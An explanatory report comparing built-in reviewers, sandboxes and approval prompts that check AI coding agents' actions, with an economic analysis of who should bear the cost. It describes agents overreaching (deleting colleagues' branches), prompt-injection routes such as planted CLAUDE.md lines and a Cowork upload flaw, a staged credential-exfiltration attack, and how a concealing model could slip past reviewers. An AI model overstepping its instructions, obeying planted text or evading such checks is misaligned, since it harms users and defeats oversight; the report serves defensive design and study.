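# Should AI vendors build checks on an agent's decisions into their products?

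## Agents, their actions, and who can check them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human input between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent runs commands itself. An action, also known as a tool call, is one operation that the agent asks to perform, such as a shell command, a file edit or a sent message. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, sets four conditions for an agent. It works with little oversight, it pursues a broad goal through at least three tool calls that nobody spelled out, it can change things on a computer as well as read them, and it copes with under-specified instructions. A system that meets the last two conditions will sometimes make changes based on a wrong reading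 of its instructions, and someone or something has to catch such an action, preferably before it runs. Vendors and security researchers disagree about whether the company that sells the agent should build this check into the product or leave it to users.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about Anthropic's coding agent, describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A software developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a code repository, with copies on the developer's machine and on a server the team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern to match the old ones, and prepares a command to delete them. But the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and colleagues may still be working on some of the branches on the server.

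What happens next affects three parties. The user is the person who gives the agent its task, here the developer. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent on its own systems or for its customers, here the developer's employer. The vendor is the company that sells the agent product, whether or not it trained the underlying model.

### Why the agent might do it

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could produce this same delete command.

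- **Overreach** (Anthropic writes "overeager behavior"): the agent acts to further the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised. The developer wanted less clutter, and the agent extended the tidying to the server.
- **Honest mistake:** the agent has a fact wrong, for instance treating a colleague's branch as the developer's own.
- **Prompt injection:** someone has hidden instructions in content the agent reads, perhaps a file in the repository, to turn it from the user's task to the attacker's.
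- **A misaligned model:** the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not then see this in practice, though it tested every model it released for it.

A developer who sees the command and can allow or deny it has the best chance of catching overreach, because they know whether they meant the server. They still have to read the command and recognise the part that points at the server rather than the laptop. An honest mistake is harder to see, because the developer would have to know who owns each branch, and they are less likely to check when a pattern matches forty names. With prompt injection, the developer sees the command but not the text that led to it. A command that sends passwords to a strange address would stand out during a branch clean-up, but a deletion would not.

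A model that concealed its aim could choose actions that each look ordinary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) concede in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that such a model could evade the automated reviewer they built at OpenAI by submitting a request that looks benign, or by acting in places the reviewer does not cover. A person answering permission prompts is no better able to catch these actions.

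### Where a check could sit

The earliest place for a check is the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model behind the company's coding agent Codex, warns that a simple request like "reset the branch" can mask commands that destroy data. OpenAI had found that its models were more likely to run such commands when they encountered edits the user had made in the meantime. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. This kind of training makes destructive commands less likely wherever the model runs, but it cannot tell the model which branches a particular team still needs, and it does not block a destructive command if the model issues one anyway.

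A sandbox instead restricts the agent's environment, limiting which files and networks its actions can reach. By default, OpenAI runs Codex with network access off and limits edits to the current workspace, so the delete command could not reach the team's server, whichever of the four reasons was behind it. But the agent also can't push finished work to the server. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured. Once the developer allows the connection to the server, a limit on network addresses can't block a deletion while allowing a push.

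A built-in reviewer is a separate model, or a separate call to a model, that the vendor ships with the product to allow or block an action before it runs. It can compare the command with the user's words, which a sandbox cannot do. Anthropic says its reviewer would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Lowering one tends to raise the other. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether to allow an action, while an agent that checks itself also has to finish the user's task. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimise the agent to finish that task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as one more obstacle.

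The user can also check an agent's actions through an approval prompt, which stops the agent until the user allows or denies one action. The developer, the only person who knows what "old" was supposed to mean, could say no. But users become less attentive as prompts accumulate, a problem called approval fatigue, and the products offer ways to avoid the prompts. An allow rule is a user's standing instruction that a class of actions may run without asking. A bypass mode lets actions run with almost no prompts or review. A developer who had already allowed every command of git, the program that manages branches, would not see a prompt for this one.

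The developer's employer can also set rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code blocks a matching command even in bypass mode, so the employer could use deny rules to forbid deletions on the server. But these rules match a command as written, and an agent can often write the same command another way. The employer could also protect important branches on the server itself, where the agent's settings have no effect. Logs can help the team find out what was deleted and perhaps restore it, but they don't prevent the deletion. As a deployer of its own agent, Codex, OpenAI says it requires the agent to run inside the sandbox, lets it reach expected network destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

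An outside firm could monitor the agent instead, though there is less evidence on this option. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 26 security plugins for agents as of April 2026, several of them from outside firms. But these are programs that a customer installs, which falls short of having an outside firm monitor the agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic brought in Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs to attack its safeguards in tests, not to monitor live sessions. An independent monitor would have no agent of its own to defend, but it would depend on the vendor or the customer for every command and log it saw.

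### Who can see and change what

How much a vendor can check depends on whether it trained the agent's model. Anthropic and OpenAI each train a model and sell an agent built on it, but most vendors use another company's model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Besides the makers of those three, only Chinese developers ran their own models.

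If a firm of the more common kind sold the branch-cleaning agent, it could write the agent's instructions, choose its tools, add a sandbox and rent a second model as a reviewer, but it could not retrain the model it had rented. The model's maker could retrain it, but might not know which tools the firm had connected or that a deletion would affect a shared server. The employer knows the repository but cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe this split in platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as HubSpot's Breeze. The platform provider cannot anticipate every use, the business cannot see inside the model, and neither fully controls what the other contributes.

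Consumer products in the index accordingly tended to come with protections, while the builder platforms generally offered optional modules and left the rest to the customer. OpenAI does both, shipping Codex with a sandbox but leaving AgentKit's customers to arrange protections. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 products. They worked from public documents, so some of those vendors may have had protections they didn't describe.

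### Built, on by default, mandatory

People debating whether vendors should build in a check often treat three questions as one: whether the vendor builds it, whether it is on by default, and whether the customer can turn it off.

A vendor can build a reviewer into its product without requiring customers to use it. When Anthropic launched Claude Code's reviewer, which it calls auto mode, developers had to enable it with a command-line option, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started with it on. By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the default starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. It has never been mandatory. A user can leave it with a keystroke, and an administrator can disable it for a whole organisation. OpenAI built a comparable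 reviewer for Codex in April 2026, but as of May, approval prompts still went to the user unless someone chose the reviewer instead, according to OpenAI's documentation.

Whether the customer can turn a check off may depend on whether "the customer" means an organisation or one of its employees. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, an enterprise can replace part of the policy that the reviewer applies, and its version takes precedence over anything an individual user writes. Similarly, OpenAI chose to require a sandbox for its own Codex sessions, and its developers have to use it. Someone can want vendors to build reviewers without wanting them to be compulsory for anyone, but an employer worried about its branches might want a reviewer that its developers cannot switch off.

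### The two positions

The argument for vendor-built checks is that the vendor knows the agent best. It has a record of how the agent fails and can put a check at a point every action must pass through, and an automated check need not become less reliable by the two-hundredth command. Anthropic argues that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and reports that its reviewer matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. However, Anthropic ran or commissioned those tests, and it sells the product. Trębacz and colleagues add that users who tire of prompts give the agent full access, write very broad allow rules, or approve commands they do not understand. If that is right, the agent's actions would often go unreviewed without the vendor's reviewer.

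One argument for having the user and the deployer check an agent's actions is that a request can leave out the information needed to judge them. "Clean up old branches," for example, doesn't specify which branches the user wants deleted. Wang and colleagues argue that intent can only come from the human, and that even a perfect model could not recover information the user never gave. A reviewer that has to infer intent is also open to the same kind of manipulation as the agent it guards, whereas a written rule about which folder the agent may read leaves nothing to infer. The developer's team also has a strong reason to set the limits itself, because it loses the work if the agent deletes the branches.

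Part of this second argument is out of date. Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 products used a model to check each action against the user's request, and they concluded that the industry had decided against such checks. But Anthropic had described such a reviewer in March 2026, and OpenAI released a similar one in April. The argument from missing information still holds, though it is weaker than it first appears. A reviewer only has to detect that the developer hasn't said which branches they meant, then block the command or pass the question back.

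Whether reviewers can do that reliably is an empirical question, and there is some reason to doubt that they can. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger correctly but then treated a loosely related remark from the user as consent. Wang and colleagues accept models as filters for clearly safe or clearly dangerous actions, and they agree that current approval prompts exhaust people. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. It is unclear whether that recommendation would cover a shared branch containing a colleague's unfinished work.

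## How the built-in reviewers in coding agents work

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed descriptions of their reviewers. The descriptions are good evidence of what a vendor can build, because customers already use the products, but they are not good evidence of how often the reviewers are right. Anthropic's reviewer judges most of the commands an agent issues, while OpenAI's judges only requests to go beyond a sandbox.

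### Which actions Claude Code reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions before any model judges them. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the program first compares an action with the customer's rules. A deny rule stops the action, an allow rule usually lets it run, and an ask rule triggers an approval prompt. If no rule applies, the agent can read files, and edit those in its working directory, without review. In March 2026, Anthropic said it exempts these edits because the user can look over them afterwards through version control, the system that records changes to the code.

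Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. That includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the working directory. Changes to some protected files inside the working directory also go to the classifier, even if the customer has an allow rule for them.

Other allow rules can keep a dangerous command away from the reviewer. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that effectively allow any code to run, such as a rule covering every shell command or every Python script. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic acknowledges that one of these can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. A rule allowing every git command would probably stay in force, because Anthropic's list of suspended rules covers shells, interpreters and package runners but does not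 mention git. The command to delete the team's branches would then run without review. A customer can prevent this with a setting that suspends every shell allow rule while auto mode is on, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

### A fast filter and a slower second look

Suppose the developer had no such rule, so the delete command reaches the classifier. In the design that Anthropic described in March, a model reads the conversation and the command, then outputs a single token (the smallest unit of text it can produce), either "yes" to block or "no" to allow. The model is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "no", the command runs; otherwise, the same material goes to a second stage, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it decides.

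The two stages exist because reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, and most actions are harmless. A cautious filter that didn't reason would block too much of the work, so the second stage reasons only about the actions the first one blocks. In Anthropic's test on its employees' traffic, the second stage cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, though in separate tests it also released some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Because it reviews only blocked actions, it can't offset that loss by catching dangerous ones that the first stage missed.

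Claude Code originally sent the classifier a separate request from the developer's machine. In the newer arrangement, which Anthropic calls server-side review, Claude Code has the server check actions as part of the requests that already run the agent's model. If the server does not offer review for a session, Claude Code goes back to sending its own requests, by default to Claude Sonnet 5, though customers can choose a different model. Only a company that controls the service running the model can put a check there, so a vendor that rents its model would need the model's maker to offer one.

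### What counts as permission

Anthropic writes the part of the classifier's instructions on how to interpret an action, and this part is the same for every customer. It tells the classifier to judge what a command would do, whatever form the command takes. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier judges the script. It treats a chain of commands as one action.

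The fixed instructions also define consent. A user's request authorises what it states, and Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chose as unauthorised until the user approves it. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. In one case adapted from the company's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation, but the agent had chosen which job to delete, and that job might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion.

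Anthropic's current documentation is stricter still, and requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to clear a block. "You can force-push" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. To approve the branch clean-up, the developer would have to specify branches on the server, which the original request did not do.

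However, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. That makes the reviewer more important, because the agent may guess, for example, which branches the user meant when it would otherwise have asked.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. The agent cannot lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code removes the message when it condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

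### The parts a customer can edit

In March the fixed instructions had three slots for the customer's own policy. The first described the environment by naming the code repositories, storage and internal services the classifier should treat as trusted. The second listed actions to block, and Anthropic supplied more than twenty rules for it. The third listed exceptions. All three came with defaults, so a customer could start without writing anything.

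Anthropic's October 2026 documentation splits the block rules into "soft" and "hard" blocks, which makes four lists. An exception or a sufficiently specific request from the user can override a soft block but not a hard one. The built-in hard block covers data exfiltration, which means sending private data outside the customer's control. To do that anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Customers write their entries in ordinary prose, as they might explain their systems to a new engineer, and the classifier interprets them.

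Developers cannot remove their employer's entries from these lists, but they can add exceptions that can override the employer's soft blocks. Anthropic therefore says the combined lists are "not a hard policy boundary". To ban deletions more firmly, the employer can use deny rules or a hard block, though a hard block still depends on the classifier recognising the deletion.

Customers can also weaken the reviewer by accident. If they write their own list of soft blocks and leave out the short marker that stands for the defaults, they discard every built-in soft block, including those against force pushes and production deployments.

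Teams that keep the default rules also get Anthropic's changes to them. In March, the defaults blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, which Anthropic described as a way of bypassing review. By November, the defaults allowed these pushes, though the classifier still checked what they contained. Some teams will welcome this, but teams that rely on a colleague reading all code before it reaches the main branch will have to notice the new default before they can restore the stop with an ask rule or protect the branch on the server.

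### What the classifier cannot read

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that it owns the files it wants to delete. It removes tool output because prompt injection usually arrives there. If a file tells the agent to send a project's passwords to a web address, the classifier never reads the file, only the agent's command to send the passwords, which the user did not ask for.

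Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases of overreach. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's framing influence the decision more. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

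The drawback is that the classifier often lacks the facts behind a command. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot check whether that name came from a real list of jobs or the agent made it up. It also can't use the output of an earlier command to confirm that a repository is public. If the agent writes a forced deletion whose target is a variable (a placeholder for a folder), the classifier may be unable to determine which folder would be deleted. In that case, Anthropic has the classifier block the command until the user names the folder or the agent repeats the command with the actual path.

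Anthropic has been restoring some of this context to the classifier. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Customers can attach their own notes to a tool's output for the classifier to read. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a team can keep with its code.

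The classifier reads CLAUDE.md, which is hard to square with how Claude Code treats a project's other files. Claude Code ignores classifier rules in a project's own settings files because, as Anthropic explains, a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions. But a downloaded project can also include a CLAUDE.md file, and *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) lists such files among the places where a planted instruction would take effect again each time the agent starts. Anthropic's example of a useful entry is a restriction, "never force push". An attacker's permissive line would reach the classifier the same way, though the classifier might not accept it as the user's consent.

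In Anthropic's documentation, this description of what the classifier reads applies only to requests that Claude Code itself sends. The exclusions may not apply when the server does the review.

### Incoming content and work passed between agents

Hiding web pages and files from the classifier does not protect the agent, which still has to read them to do its job. A separate check on Anthropic's servers, called a probe, scans tool output before it reaches the agent. If the text looks like an attempt at prompt injection, the probe passes it on with a warning to be suspicious and return to what the user asked for. To succeed, an attacker has to redirect the agent despite any warning and then get it to issue a command that the classifier accepts as part of the user's task, without the classifier having read the attacker's text. Anthropic argues that getting past both defenses is much harder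 than getting past either one. The classifier might still accept a deletion planted by an attacker if it looks like part of a clean-up the user requested.

Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a task. This complicates checking for the user's consent, because the main agent's instructions appear in the subagent's conversation where the user's messages would be. If the main agent has misread "clean up old branches" as an order to delete forty branches from the server, the subagent's instructions will contain that order, and the deletions will look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words.

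Claude Code's reviewer checks a subagent's actions as they happen, then reviews all of its work again at the end in case the subagent read something hostile along the way. If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report to the main agent, with a warning at the top. Since the original design, Anthropic has added a review of messages that agents send each other during the work.

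### After Claude Code blocks an action

When Claude Code blocks a command, it tells the agent and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the restriction. An agent that could not delete branches from the server might delete only the developer's local copies, or report back with a list of the branches. Anthropic considers mistaken blocks tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after each.

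The agent also receives a reason, but in most sessions this is now only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", so the agent learns less about what would be acceptable than it would from a written explanation. The user can look up the blocked command and let the agent retry it.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. This catches an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want, whether because of an attack or its own persistence. Customers can't change either number. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a prompted action.

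The rule is weaker in unattended sessions. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would shut down an unattended session that reached either limit. According to the November documentation, the agent instead keeps working, though the blocked action does not run. This allows an overnight job to continue after a run of mistaken blocks, but it also allows a malfunctioning agent to continue after twenty dangerous attempts.

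### Codex starts with a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex doesn't review edits and commands that stay inside its sandbox. The agent has to ask before it runs a command or edits files outside the sandbox, or uses the network. It also needs approval for some calls to connected applications and for opening a new website in the browser. With Auto-review on, these requests go to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

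The agent's action would go to this reviewer under either reading of the branch request. The team's server is outside the sandbox. The developer's local branches are in the workspace, but git records them in the project's .git folder, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex makes that folder read-only.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue; after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, so the reviewer reduced interruptions by a factor of 240.

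OpenAI describes the snapshot as illustrative, and the proportions would change with a different sandbox or kind of work. It shows how a sandbox can reduce the number of decisions to a manageable level, but not whether those decisions were correct. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been dangerous, and some of the seven denied may have been harmless.

The second agent reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives the user's messages, the updates that the main agent has shown the user, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This reviewer could see a list of branches with their authors and notice that some belong to colleagues. But it could also read a misleading claim by the agent or an instruction planted in a file. Anthropic found that its classifier did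 better without this material, but that may not hold for a different model with different instructions.

The reviewer also grades the risk of each request. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies any action it grades as critical. This resembles Anthropic's division between soft and hard blocks. In both products, the user can authorise some dangerous actions but not others, and the vendor decides which by default, though the customer can change this.

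A denial comes with a written reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. Codex stops work on the user's current request after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can authorise one more attempt at the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse after taking the user's approval into account. These details come from OpenAI's May documentation. Some may have changed, since Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before 7 August 2026.

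### What each design leaves unreviewed

The clearest difference concerns damage inside the project folder. If a Codex agent deletes a folder of the user's source files, no reviewer checks the command because it stays within the sandbox. Claude Code would send the same command to its classifier, whose default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. This difference probably matters more to a developer with a day's changes not yet saved in version control than to one whose work is already saved there.

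Codex has an advantage with actions outside the folder because its sandbox can stop a command without having to interpret it. A script that contacts an unknown server will fail even if nobody foresaw the connection. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, but auto mode can run without it, and then the classifier has to detect the danger from the text of the command. The two designs are now more similar, because commands have no network access by default when a Claude Code user turns the sandbox on. The agent lists the addresses a command needs, the classifier reviews the list with the command, and approval opens those addresses for that command only.

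Each product also has gaps in how it connects to other software. Codex always requires approval for a call to a connected application if the application labels the call as destructive, which leaves some of the decision with whoever wrote the label. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes many tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once before it runs but does not review the calls inside it. In both products, broad allow rules can defeat the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file at OpenAI that always allowed the command to start another copy of Codex with its sandbox and approvals turned off.

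A sandbox has a similar weakness when a permitted address can do more than its owner expected. Anthropic learned this when an outside party reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. An attacker could plant a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent would then upload the user's files to that account through the approved address. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carried the session's own credentials. A reviewer that compared the upload with the user's request might have caught the attack, which is a reason to use both a sandbox and a reviewer.

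### When the reviewer gives no answer

A reviewer can fail to reach a decision, for example because a connection drops or the model returns something the program cannot read. Both vendors treat this as a refusal. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, and after ten such responses in a row it can stop the agent's current turn. Codex also refuses an action if the review fails. If the review times out, the action still does not run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

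This choice makes the agent depend on the reviewer being available. Many companies route their AI traffic through a gateway, which is their own program for monitoring or filtering it. Anthropic warns that a gateway that cuts responses short can remove the verdict, and Claude Code will then refuse actions that the server may have approved. This is inconvenient, but allowing actions without a verdict would let an attacker disable the check by disrupting it. Claude Code can also deny an action that a customer's script changes after the server has reviewed it, because the verdict applied to a different command.

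The exception is the final review of a subagent. If the classifier is unavailable then, Claude Code delivers the subagent's report with a note telling the main agent to verify the work. Withholding the report would not undo actions the subagent has already taken, but it could keep hostile text away from the main agent. Anthropic has chosen to rely on the note instead.

### What the vendors say their reviewers cannot do

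Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety, and OpenAI says the same of Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers both misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved. They were working on fixes but did not expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. They say OpenAI gave up the predictability of traditional security rules for a reviewer that can take context into account.

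A deceived user is a particularly difficult case. In February 2026, during a staged attack inside Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the machine's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a check based on the user's intentions cannot detect such an attack when the user has typed the instruction, and that only limits on file and network access would stop it.

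The hard block on data exfiltration may now cover part of this case, because it applies whatever the user has asked for. But the classifier still has to recognise the encoded upload as exfiltration, while a sandbox that keeps the credentials out of reach doesn't depend on detection. An approval prompt would have been little help, since the employee already believed the task was legitimate.

### The same idea in other products

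Both companies have extended their reviewers beyond programming tools. OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "Permissions") describes Auto-review in the ChatGPT desktop app, with the same workspace boundary. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would come to most of its Claude apps. Many users of these apps are not programmers. Anthropic had argued for approval prompts in Claude Code on the grounds that developers could read the commands, and it has said that office workers should not have to. For them, the realistic alternatives to a built-in reviewer are a strict sandbox or no effective check.

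The data company Snowflake offers a comparable mode, still in preview, for its agent CoCo. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, CoCo runs routine actions without asking and consults the user when an action looks risky or does not match the user's intent. In Claude Code and Codex, a blocked agent first looks for another route, so Snowflake's users will probably be interrupted more often for the same number of suspicious actions, but they can decide on each one themselves. The setting applies to the whole machine, so a developer who turns it on for a throwaway experiment also turns it on for every other project there.

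## The economics of checking, and why a vendor might decline

Anthropic and OpenAI pay to run their reviewers, but most of the losses that the reviewers prevent would have fallen on customers. Another vendor might therefore decide that a reviewer isn't worth building. Economists and lawyers who study accidents have worked out when a decision like that leaves people worse off overall. They wrote about cars, polluters and restaurants, but their reasoning also applies to a deleted branch, an accident that more than one party could have prevented.

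### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In his influential 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them (as recounted in Posner, 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). By that standard, it is wasteful to spend $1,000 preventing a $200 loss, and also to suffer a $200 loss that someone could have prevented for $10. Calabresi wanted the law to make the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible, meaning whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

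Whether the vendor or the employer can prevent harm from an agent at lower cost depends on the precaution. A vendor can build a reviewer once and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas an employer that built its own would bear the full cost. But the employer can protect a branch on its own server in a few minutes, and it already knows which branches matter.

Often nobody knows who could avoid a loss most cheaply. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, would put the cost on the party who, if that choice proves wrong, can most easily get the cheaper avoider to act. A vendor that bore the losses could change a default for every customer at once, or offer a discount to teams that protect their branches. An individual developer can't negotiate with a vendor over how its reviewer is designed, although a large employer might.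 So in unclear cases, this argument favours putting the cost on the vendor, at least for products sold to individuals.

Calabresi and Melamed also explain why a vendor's small share of the losses cannot be the only reason for a missing check. If bargaining were free and everyone were perfectly informed, customers would pay the vendor to build any reviewer worth more to them than it cost. When such a reviewer is missing, something must have prevented that bargain. Customers may not know what they are buying, or the people who suffer the losses may not be customers.

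*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through a person's online accounts, applies similar reasoning. It would make the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the scope the user authorised, and the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. The paper presents this as a useful principle that its economic model suggests but does not prove. The principle also wouldn't settle the branch case, where the dispute is whether "old branches" included the ones on the server.

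### When both sides can take care

The search for a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out this assumption and uses a more general model. Applied to agents, let x be what the vendor spends on care and y what the user spends, including time. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more, and an accident causes harm h. The best outcome minimises

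x + y + p(x, y)h

and it usually requires some care from both. A developer who asks the agent to "delete my merged local branches" makes a mistake less likely and also gives the reviewer a clearer request to compare with the command. In other cases one party's care replaces the other's. If the server refuses to delete protected branches, the reviewer adds little protection there.

In the model, someone who bears the whole loss will keep spending on care until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. A vendor that bears 2% of the loss will stop when another dollar prevents $50 of expected harm, because it would bear only $1 of that harm. But if the vendor had to compensate users in full, users would have no financial reason to write clear requests or protect their branches. Shavell's solution is to compensate only victims who took reasonable care.

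*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to agents and warns that any party not exposed to losses will tend to underinvest in preventing them. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to blame, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. Approval prompts can have the same effect, because a developer who clicks "allow" on a deletion appears to have chosen it, even if the vendor's agent misread the request.

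Liability could increase the vendor's share. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to hold developers liable for harm their agents cause, partly to give them a financial reason to design safer products. Vendors might insure against such claims, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a type of professional insurance that might cover a developer sued over a negligently built agent. In Shavell's model, insurance preserves the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe that care and adjust the premium. An insurer would therefore need to know how often a vendor's reviewer misses the agent's mistakes.

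Even careful people can do too much of something risky. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of motorists who drive more than they should because, as long as they drive with due care, they don't have to pay for the accidents that still happen. A reviewer could similarly lead people to use agents more by making it practical to leave them running overnight. If it caught 83% of dangerous actions, losses would return to their old level once people ran about six times as many actions. The extra use might be worthwhile if the customers who benefit also bear the losses, but not necessarily if the losses fall on colleagues or strangers.

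### Quality that buyers cannot see

Shavell's 1980 paper also considers restaurants and food poisoning. Suppose diners know how risky restaurants are on average but can't tell which ones are careful. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more, because diners have no reason to prefer it to a cheaper one. If restaurants are not liable for the illness they cause, none has a financial reason to take adequate care.

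*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that hidden quality can destroy a market. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers can't see q. At any price P up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than P to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is P/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth only 0.75P to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay P, and no cars sell at any price.

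Customers also have trouble judging a reviewer's quality. They notice a false block immediately, but may never learn about a miss that caused no visible damage. Dangerous actions are also rare, so customers learn little from their own experience. If a team encountered three in a year, a reviewer that catches 60% of dangerous actions would have about a 22% chance of catching all three, and the team could easily mistake it for an excellent one. Vendors therefore have more reason to compete on speed and low friction than on catching dangerous actions.

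The comparison with used cars is imperfect. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas a vendor may not know its reviewer's miss rate. Some customers can also run tests before they buy. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, which makes testing easier for a company with the staff to do it. A guarantee could help, since a vendor that promised to pay for misses would have a reason to reduce them. But Shavell notes that customers who underestimate a risk won't want to pay extra for a guarantee against it.

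A vendor may also invest in safety even if it bears none of the losses directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to other firms, and assumes that the company has no liability for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation. The company still has a reason to invest, because accidents are costly to the firms that pay it for access. That incentive depends on those firms noticing the improvement, and a reviewer's miss rate is harder for them to observe than its speed.

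### A test for one batch of actions

Reviewing a batch of actions is worthwhile for society, meaning everyone affected, if

dangerous actions × share caught × loss from each > cost of reviews + false blocks × cost of each

The vendor, by contrast, counts only the share of the loss it would bear itself, through refunds, legal claims or lost business. It then adds whatever it earns because customers face fewer interruptions.

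Take a batch of 720 reviews, the number in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot. The other inputs are assumptions, and the results do not describe any real product:

- Each review costs one cent.
- The reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and each false block costs $1.
- One action in the batch is dangerous and would cause a $200 loss.
- The reviewer has an 83% chance of catching it.

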